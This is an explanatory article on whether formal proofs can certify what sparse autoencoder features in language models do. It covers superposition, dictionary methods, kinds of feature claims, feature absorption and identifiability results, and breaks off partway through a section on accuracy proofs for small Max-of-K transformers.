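# Formal Bounds on Sparse Autoencoder Features: Can Proofs Certify What a Learned Feature Does?

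## Background: learned features, overlapping directions and proofs about networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal activity. Since about 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activity inside a language model as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers call these items features and describe many of them by what activates them, such as French text or expressions of doubt. In a separate and much smaller line of work, researchers prove theorems about trained networks, for example that a particular model answers correctly on at least 95% of all possible inputs. Combining the two would mean proving something about what a learned feature does.

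### Inside a transformer

Language models such as GPT-4 and Llama are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096.

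A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, linearly transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the token's vector. The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are the MLP's neurons. A simple choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

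### Superposition

An activation vector is the vector at any chosen point in this process. Researchers who tried to interpret these vectors one neuron at a time kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that this happens because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They model the activation vector as a weighted sum $\sum_i f_i v_i$ of $n$ unit-length directions $v_i$ in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$. The strengths $f_i$ are never negative and are mostly zero on any one input, and the inner product of any two distinct directions is at most $\epsilon$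 in absolute value. A nonzero inner product is called interference.

One of Elhage's toy models fits five features into a plane by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have an inner product of 0.31, and the others $-0.81$. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring the vector along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is inactive. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes this false reading. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active with strength 1, the false reading is 0.62, and that threshold no longer removes it. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how features that are frequent, important or must be represented with low error tend to get directions with less overlap, while the model packs the rare ones together.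 *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive inner products as the harmful ones, because they produce spurious activity.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a layer of that width can fit far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions. If the model uses more than 4,096 of them for features, a dictionary of 4,096 directions can't include them all, which is why researchers train dictionaries with more directions than the layer has dimensions.

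Researchers disagree about how much superposition real language models contain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is less sure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but still struggle to guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may serve another purpose in combination with others. The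 same worry applies to features in a learned dictionary.

### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

An SAE is an attempt to recover the list of directions from activity alone. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes $m$ numbers, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, w_i$$

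The $b$ terms are learned offsets, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A feature, often called a "latent", therefore consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the vector. The number $m$ is the dictionary size. Training makes the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small on a large sample of text.

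Three versions of $\sigma$ are common. Take four features whose values before $\sigma$ are $-0.4$, $0.3$, $1.2$ and $2.1$. ReLU keeps the three positive values. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues brought to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps only values above a learned threshold $\theta$, so with $\theta = 1$ it keeps $1.2$ and $2.1$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, so with $k = 1$ it keeps only $2.1$. ReLU needs an added penalty on the total activity to keep the number of active features down, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that this penalty shrinks every activation toward zero. TopK doesn't need the penalty. The choice also affects what a proof has to handle, because a feature under ReLU or JumpReLU is active when one weighted sum passes one threshold, whereas under TopK its activity depends on how all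 the other features compare with it.

SAE dictionaries are large. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses published SAEs with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small (width 768), 16,384 for Gemma-2B (width 2,048) and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The Llama dictionary is 32 times the width of its layer, and its native rule keeps 192 features active at a time, about one in 680. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

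Even that dictionary missed a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A common score, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, was 98.2%. That sounds far better only because zeroing the activations is so destructive.

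A transcoder has the same two-part form as an SAE, but it predicts the activations at the next layer from those at the current one. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation, unlike an SAE's features, which describe a state.

A crosscoder, the subject of Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues' *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), takes in the activations of several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one shared set of features. Each feature has a single strength on a given token and a separate direction for every layer:

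$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$. In practice the layers share less than this design suggests: *fmxcoders* reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive each feature of a standard crosscoder.

### What counts as a proof

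Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the word "proof" a precise form, which they applied to small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. A proof has a computation $C$, which takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument $Q$, which shows that this number is a valid bound whatever the weights are:

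$$\text{for every model } M': \quad C(M') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M'(t))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the model's average score $f$ over inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$. People write $Q$ once, on paper or in a proof assistant. Running $C$ on the model's weights then gives the bound for that model, and the record of the run completes the proof.

Researchers use their understanding of a network to design $C$ so that it needs little compute to check what they believe matters. If they have misunderstood the network, $C$ returns a bound that is weak but still true.

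Whether these proofs are worthwhile depends on how much computation they take. A compact proof takes much less computation to check than running the model on every input. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Gross counts only the time it takes to check a proof, not the time it takes to find one. This measure excludes months spent studying a network and the time spent training a crosscoder.

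The $C$ that takes the least compute ignores the weights and returns zero. This bound is valid, since accuracy cannot fall below 0%, but useless. A bound is vacuous when it is true but no better than what we know without looking at the model. For predicting text, the natural reference point is a guesser that gives every token the same probability. With Llama-3-8B's vocabulary, that guesser's loss is 16.97 bits per token, so a proof that the model's loss is at most 17 bits per token would be vacuous.

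### Three kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in some set, which may be infinite. Interval bound propagation is a standard way to prove such a guarantee. It tracks a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, and uses the bounds on each operation's inputs to compute bounds on its result. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 1. Then $2x_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $-3x_2$ lies between $-3$ and $-1.5$. Adding these ranges and the constant gives a range from $-2$ to $1.5$, so the output after ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5. If the same weighted sum were the encoder of a JumpReLU feature with threshold 2, this arithmetic would prove that the feature is inactive for every input in these ranges. Here $C$ is the arithmetic on the endpoints, and $Q$ is the observation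 that a constant times a variable takes its extreme values at the ends of the variable's range.

Intervals leave out how quantities depend on one another. If two neurons both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the intervals give a range of $-1$ to 1. This error builds up over layers, and the usual remedy is to split the inputs into many smaller cases and compute bounds for each. A verifier is a program that automates such reasoning. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

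A cruder way to follow an error through a network uses the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$, the smallest $K$ for which $\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le K \lVert x - y \rVert$ for all $x$ and $y$. An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the input causes an error of at most $K\varepsilon$ in the output. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this rule to follow a crosscoder's reconstruction error from each layer to the next. The constants multiply, so with $K = 2$ at each of 32 layers, the proof must allow for an error that grows more than four-billion-fold, even if no real input comes near that. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. JumpReLU has no finite one, because at the threshold an arbitrarily small change in the input moves the output from 0 to $\theta$. TopK jumps in the same way when two features are nearly tied for the last of the $k$ places.

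An exact average over a known dataset, found by running the model on every item, is a different sort of guarantee. No bound can be tighter, but the average doesn't show how the model behaves on text outside the dataset, and it can be good even if the model does terribly on a few items. Computing it can also take a lot of compute when the dataset is every possible input. Gross told Filan that this takes about a minute for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, and that for twenty numbers it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. Compact proofs bound the same average with less compute by sorting the inputs into groups, bounding the worst case within each group, and combining these bounds according to each group's weight.

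Statistical guarantees need only a random sample, and they hold with high probability over the draw of that sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use Hoeffding's inequality. If a loss always lies in an interval of width $\Delta$, and $\hat{R}$ is its average over $N$ independent samples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true average $R$ satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

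Llama-3-8B had a measured loss of 5.300 bits, and the bound computed from 5,008 text sequences is 5.593 bits at 95% confidence, which is far from vacuous. Computing this bound doesn't require understanding the network. However, sampling bounds are weak for rare events. Suppose a feature stays silent on 10,000 random passages that do not fit its label. With 95% confidence, it is active on fewer than 0.03% of such passages, but that still allows up to 300,000 exceptions in a billion. This limit also applies only to passages from the same source as the sample, so an adversary can choose text that it doesn't cover.

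### What supports a feature's label

Feature labels currently have weaker support than any of these guarantees would provide. A researcher or another language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active, writes a description, and may test how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" was too broad but still scored well, because the scoring mostly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the feature was active and barely penalised them for covering other cases. They expect this problem to worsen as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

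A feature's label needs testing even when reconstruction error is low. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly and contain no structure. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Teams that built dictionaries for the same model also reported different results.

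A label of this kind generalises from examples. A theorem about when a learned feature is active, or how its activity affects the output, would be stronger. The question is whether researchers can prove one for a model of realistic size with practical resources.

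## What a provable statement about a feature would say

A label such as "French text" is too vague to prove. Someone who says that a feature represents French might mean that it is active exactly on French text, that it makes French words more likely in the output, that it belongs to a dictionary that preserves the model's behaviour, or that any other good dictionary would also contain it. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

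### Four claims and their quantifiers

Let $t$ be a text, $x(t)$ the activation vector at its last token, $z_i(t)$ the strength of feature $i$ at that token, and $w_i$ the feature's direction. Let $T$ be the set of texts a claim covers.

An activation claim states which texts make the feature active. It needs a property $X$ that is either true or false of each text:

$$\forall t \in T:\quad z_i(t) > 0 \iff X(t)$$

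The claim has two halves. The feature has no false alarms if $z_i(t) > 0$ implies $X(t)$, and no misses if $X(t)$ implies $z_i(t) > 0$.

An effect claim states how much the feature's activity changes the output. Let $M(t)$ be the model's output, $M_{-i}(t)$ its output after a researcher subtracts $z_i(t)\,w_i$ from $x(t)$, and $s$ some quantity of interest, such as the score of the token "Paris":

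$$\forall t \in T \text{ with } z_i(t) > 0:\quad s(M(t)) - s(M_{-i}(t)) \ge c$$

A replacement claim concerns the whole dictionary. Let $\hat{M}(t)$ be the output when the reconstruction $\hat{x}(t)$ takes the place of $x(t)$, and let $L$ be the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\hat{M}(t)) - L(M(t))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This version is an average, which sampling can bound with high confidence. A stronger version would bound the difference for every $t$ in $T$.

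An identity claim quantifies over other dictionaries. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of dictionaries that do the job equally well, for example all those of a given size and sparsity with a small enough reconstruction error:

$$\forall (z', w') \in \mathcal{C}\;\; \exists j:\quad \lVert w_i - w'_j \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; |z_i(t) - z'_j(t)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } t \in T$$

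A toy case shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. Suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, the second is 1 for text about food and 0 otherwise, and later layers use only the first. One dictionary has the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and reconstructs every vector exactly. Its food feature is active exactly on text about food, but removing it never changes the output. Another dictionary adds a third feature, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and uses it alone for French text about food. It also reconstructs every vector exactly, so the replacement claim holds for both dictionaries. But its French feature is inactive on French text about food, so the activation claim for "French" is false, even though removing the feature still changes the output whenever it is active. The identity claim for the French feature also fails, because the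 feature is active on different text in two equally accurate dictionaries.

Now suppose that later layers read both entries but a dictionary contains only the French feature. That feature may be active exactly on French text, strongly affect the output and appear in every training run, yet replacing the activations with this dictionary's reconstructions would lose everything about food. An identity claim does not involve $X$ or the output, so a feature that appears in every training run could still have the wrong label or no effect.

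Replacement and identity claims are easier to state, since nobody has to define $X$. For the same reason, neither can justify a label.

### Writing the property down

Proving an activation claim requires evaluating $X$, so a program must be able to compute $X$. This rules out a description like "expressions of doubt." An ordinary search pattern would qualify, but it matches only spelling, and many features also respond to meaning.

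*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured language between the two. It has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color". A lexeme also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A field matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Users can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict it to a context. For example, a pattern for colours restricted to the context "politics" matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". A feature that activates on a politician's surname after a title is written `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`.

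Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 features per layer from three dictionaries, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B, in this structured language and in ordinary English. They then tested whether text written to fit a description activated the feature. In all three dictionaries, the structured descriptions were at least as good as the English ones, within a 5% margin. On tests of whether a description matched known activating texts, the structured descriptions met that standard in only some dictionaries. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two methods that use English. The structured method gave identical descriptions of the same feature from different sample texts 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for the English methods.

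So constraining the language loses little accuracy, but it doesn't yet make $X$ computable. Only symbols have an exact definition. A list of word forms could replace a lexeme, but fields and contexts depend on judgement, which GPT-4o-mini supplied in these experiments. A finite list of colour words could replace `[:field color:]`, though the theorem would then cover only the words on the list. Alternatively, $X(t)$ could be defined as the output of a fixed judge model. This definition is exact, but a proof would then have to reason about two neural networks. The 33.6% figure also means that a different sample of texts usually led to a different formula for the same feature, so a prover would have to decide which formula to try.

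A good score on such tests is also much weaker than a claim about all texts, particularly if the non-matching texts are random, because random text is rarely a borderline case for a label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, chose non-matching sentences that closely resemble the matching ones, and these exposed explanations that were too broad.

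### Features with silent exceptions

Even when $X$ is exact, the activation claim may be false. For example, it is easy to compute whether a word begins with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that represent this property in Gemma-2-2B. In a published dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 is active on most tokens that begin with S and has an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. (F1 combines precision, the share of active cases that fit the label, with recall, the share of fitting cases that are active; a perfect score is 1.) But feature 6510 does not activate on "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter.

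A different feature, 1085, activates on variants of "short" and carries the missing information. Chanin and colleagues compared both features with the direction that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, uses to detect an initial S. Feature 1085's cosine similarity with this direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. When the researchers removed the S component from feature 1085's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. They use the term "feature absorption" for cases like this, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role and the general feature does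 not activate.

The pressure for sparsity causes this. Like the toy dictionary with a feature for French food, this one describes "short" with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four units recovered all four features when they were active independently. When feature 1 could be active only together with feature 0, one unit learned to activate for feature 0 without feature 1, and another learned the sum of both directions. They prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this hierarchical setting. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and varying the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.

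Tang and colleagues use the same term for a different failure, in which one unit responds to several features while other units never activate. They prove that training can get stuck in such states even though better solutions exist, so improved optimisation might help. It wouldn't help in the "short" case, where the training objective rewards absorption.

Feature 6510 misses "short", so the statement that it is active on every word beginning with S is false and no technique can prove it. A prover can add exceptions to $X$, but has to find them all first, and each one makes the description longer. A prover could instead show only that the feature has no false alarms. This is more promising in very sparse dictionaries, where Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features tend to have high precision and low recall. But someone who wants to use a feature to detect deception needs proof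 that it has no misses.

Larger dictionaries may reduce the problem. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove under idealised assumptions that a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity recovers both general features and the specific ones beneath them. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. For hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at the two largest sizes, and some general features that had faded at medium sizes came back. But their theory counts a feature's activity as recovered when its F1 score passes a threshold, which still allows exceptions.

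### Features that were supposed to represent reasoning

Labels for abstract behaviour have a vague $X$ and a high risk of exceptions. Several groups had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activity on worked-out solutions with activity on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features with counterexamples. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and still active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

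For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the web text, for instance three single tokens or one three-token phrase. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. This range includes small effects, and classifying each feature by whichever insertion method worked best raises the percentages. On the main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect (an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations).

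For features that survived this test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that each one might detect and wrote counterexamples over as many as ten rounds. A counterexample was a false alarm if it was a non-reasoning text that raised the feature's activity above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a miss if it was a reworded piece of reasoning that left the activity below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues examined this way met their criteria, and Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as confounds. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

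Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. They model a reasoning activation as a fixed cue of strength $a$, such as the word "wait", plus a part of total size $b$ that varies randomly across $n$ further dimensions. The dictionary contains exactly the right directions, and a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on total activity enforces sparsity. The best code then shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue loses little, but the varying part consists of many small coordinates, and its expected squared size after decoding is at most

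$$b^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, at most about 1.4% of it remains. The model is deliberately simplified, and real reasoning may not look like random variation around a cue word.

A single valid counterexample refutes a claim about all texts, so this kind of test suits activation claims well. The verdicts still depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as reasoning. They also concern individual features that researchers selected by contrast, so they do not show whether many features together represent reasoning. In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B. None improved the model's accuracy on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions, and one cut its science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. That feature clearly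 affects the output, but the effect does not support its label as a reasoning feature.

### Features that track a property without influencing the model

Statements about features can be made precise in formal languages. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simplified English grammar, then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer. In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before its operands, so a program can count how many more expressions are needed to complete the sequence. The count starts at 1, rises by $r - 1$ at each operator that takes $r$ operands, and falls by 1 at each digit. For instance, an operator that takes two operands raises the count from 1 to 2, and a digit after it lowers the count back to 1.

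Menon and colleagues found a feature that is active when exactly one more expression is needed. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, forcing the feature to its maximum should make the model write one more expression and then stop. They fixed the feature at its maximum, zero and the negative of its maximum while the model completed sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model wrote the number needed every time. In the English grammar, they found a feature for adjectives, and fixing it at a range of values had no visible effect on the mix of word types or on grammaticality.

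The four sequences are enough to refute the claim that the counter feature always matters, though too few to prove that it never does. The model completes the sequences correctly, which requires counting, so it presumably gets the count from other directions or through attention.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe can read nesting depth from a model's activations, yet removing the directions the probe uses has almost no effect. The model's behaviour depends much more on attention from each closing bracket to the latest unmatched opening bracket. But in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed a direction that represents a stack, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Evidence for an activation claim therefore can't establish or rule out an effect claim.

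Menon and colleagues tried to train features that do have effects. They added a term to the SAE's loss that compares the output from a blend of two tokens' feature strengths with the same blend of the two tokens' outputs. The term is small when the rest of the model responds to features nearly linearly. With it, the adjective feature and features for verbs and adverbs shifted the output as expected. In this grammar, what can follow these words doesn't depend on context. The method produced no such features for brackets or arithmetic, which rely on attention. Large shifts also made the English output ungrammatical.

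These languages appeal to someone who wants a theorem mainly because they supply $X$. Counting the missing expressions takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the grammar fixes each word's type, so nobody has to ask a language model whether a text fits the label. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on a transformer for the same English grammar. The best features of one kind reached an F1 score of 1 for word types, so their activation claims had no exceptions, at least on the test data. However, the models are tiny and the languages are artificial.

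### Whether another dictionary would contain the same feature

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an identity claim is true, even if two SAEs have the same dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this with a dictionary that has four directions in one plane. The directions form two pairs, and either pair can build any vector in the plane. One encoder can therefore use the first pair and another the second, with identical reconstructions but different active features.

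They then prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both satisfy the following conditions:

- Features that are active on the same input, or on any two observed inputs, must be well separated. If $S$ is the set of all features active on either input, and $D$ is the matrix of directions, then $(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2$ for every $v$ that is zero outside $S$, with $\delta < 1$.
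- For each feature, there must be two observed sets of active features that have only this feature in common.
- Within each observed set of $k$ active features, their strengths must vary enough to fill all $k$ dimensions. A constant $\zeta$ measures this diversity.
- The reconstruction error must be at most a small $\varepsilon$ on essentially every input, and the activations must have bounded size.

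The proof first matches sets of features. If $k$ sufficiently diverse inputs use the same set in one SAE and also share a set in the other, low error forces the two sets to span nearly the same subspace. To match a single feature $i$, Nelson and colleagues take two sets that overlap only in $i$ and show that their partners in the other SAE also overlap in exactly one feature, $\pi(i)$. The result is a one-to-one matching with signs $s_i = \pm 1$ such that

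$$\lVert w_i - s_i w'_{\pi(i)} \rVert \le 2\rho, \qquad \rho = \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}$$

A similar bound holds for the feature strengths, and both bounds go to zero with $\varepsilon$.

Existing SAEs are far from meeting the error condition, which requires $\rho \le \tfrac14\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 40$ on the small language model Pythia-160M. For that $k$, $\varepsilon$ must be less than 0.7% of $\zeta$, even with perfect separation ($\delta = 0$). They scaled activations to length 1, so $\zeta$ can't be much larger than 1 and the error must stay below about 0.007. The lowest mean squared error they report for Pythia is 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38. The proof gives a value of $\zeta$ much smaller than 1, which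 lowers the error limit further, because it divides a volume by the number of ways to choose 40 features from 4,096, which is more than $10^{96}$.

After the paper passed peer review, Nelson and colleagues began translating its proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The translation exposed a gap. The original diversity condition required $k$ varied inputs that share a set of active features in one SAE, but the matching step needs those same inputs to share a set in the other SAE as well, which the condition did not guarantee. Nelson and colleagues fixed this by requiring the feature strengths to fill a region of positive volume. The other SAE has only finitely many sets of active features, so at least one of them covers a substantial part of that region, and that part contains $k$ sufficiently varied inputs. Simply assuming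 that the inputs share a set in both SAEs would have made the condition about a pair of SAEs rather than each one separately.

The Lean formalization also showed that the bounds don't need two of the original assumptions. The theorem checked in Lean assumes a non-probabilistic form of the diversity condition, and the proof that this form follows from the repaired assumption exists only on paper.

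Measured agreement between SAEs is far lower than the theorem describes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave that match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For one with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and with nine seeds about 35% of features still appeared in only one SAE. Some unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although the other SAE had no similar feature.

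*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports two further problems. Adding some features from a larger SAE improved a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. When the researchers trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's features, many of those features broke down into combinations of simpler ones, so even a larger dictionary's features aren't necessarily basic units.

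More training data helps SAEs converge on the same features, but much more slowly than it improves reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched the reference features under a strict criterion, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. They also prove that features converge as data grows, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

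Part of the disagreement may come from groups of features that share a small subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a simulation with 80 features in independent directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80, but each of the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. If real dictionaries behave like this, an identity claim about the subspace could be true even if the claims about its individual features are false.

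Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about individual features. They prove that if sparse features reproduce the activations exactly and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can reproduce them exactly. Any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs. In their experiments on embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

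Paulo and Belrose's results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' theory, which predicts that dictionaries recover the most common features first. The features that Paulo and Belrose found with every seed were mostly the frequently active ones, and they found less agreement between seeds in larger dictionaries. An identity claim is therefore more plausible for a common feature in a small dictionary than for the rare, specific features that are the main reason for training large ones.

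## Proofs of accuracy for small transformers

The best-developed proofs based on interpretability bound the accuracy of a whole model and involve no learned dictionary. Gross and colleagues wrote the first of these proofs for transformers trained on Max-of-K, the task of reading K numbers and outputting the largest. In their main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 models that differ only in their random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

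Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for these models, each with its own version of the computation $C$ that produces the bound. Each strategy runs unchanged on all 151 models, and every theorem bounds a model's accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. The theorems assume exact arithmetic. Covering the rounding errors of real computers would require a further proof, which the researchers left for later.

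### How the models find the largest number

The models have one layer with a single attention head, a width of 32 and no MLP. They give their answer at the last position. A model this simple splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{scores} = \text{softmax}(\text{QK}) \cdot \text{OV} + \text{direct path}$$

The QK circuit determines how much the last position attends to each number in the input. The OV circuit determines how a number that receives attention changes the scores of the 64 possible answers. The direct path is the last number's effect on those scores through the residual stream. Multiplying the weight matrices turns each part into a 64-by-64 table, plus small corrections for position.

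The tables show a simple algorithm in which the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it. Each increase of 1 adds about 1.24 to a number's attention score, and the softmax exponentiates these scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. On the input 20, 35, 38, 40, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention. The OV circuit does the copying, since attention to a number raises that number's output score above the others by about 22 on average. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs have a maximum that small. Entries of the direct path are only about 2.5 in size, and removing the effect of position on attention leaves accuracy unchanged.

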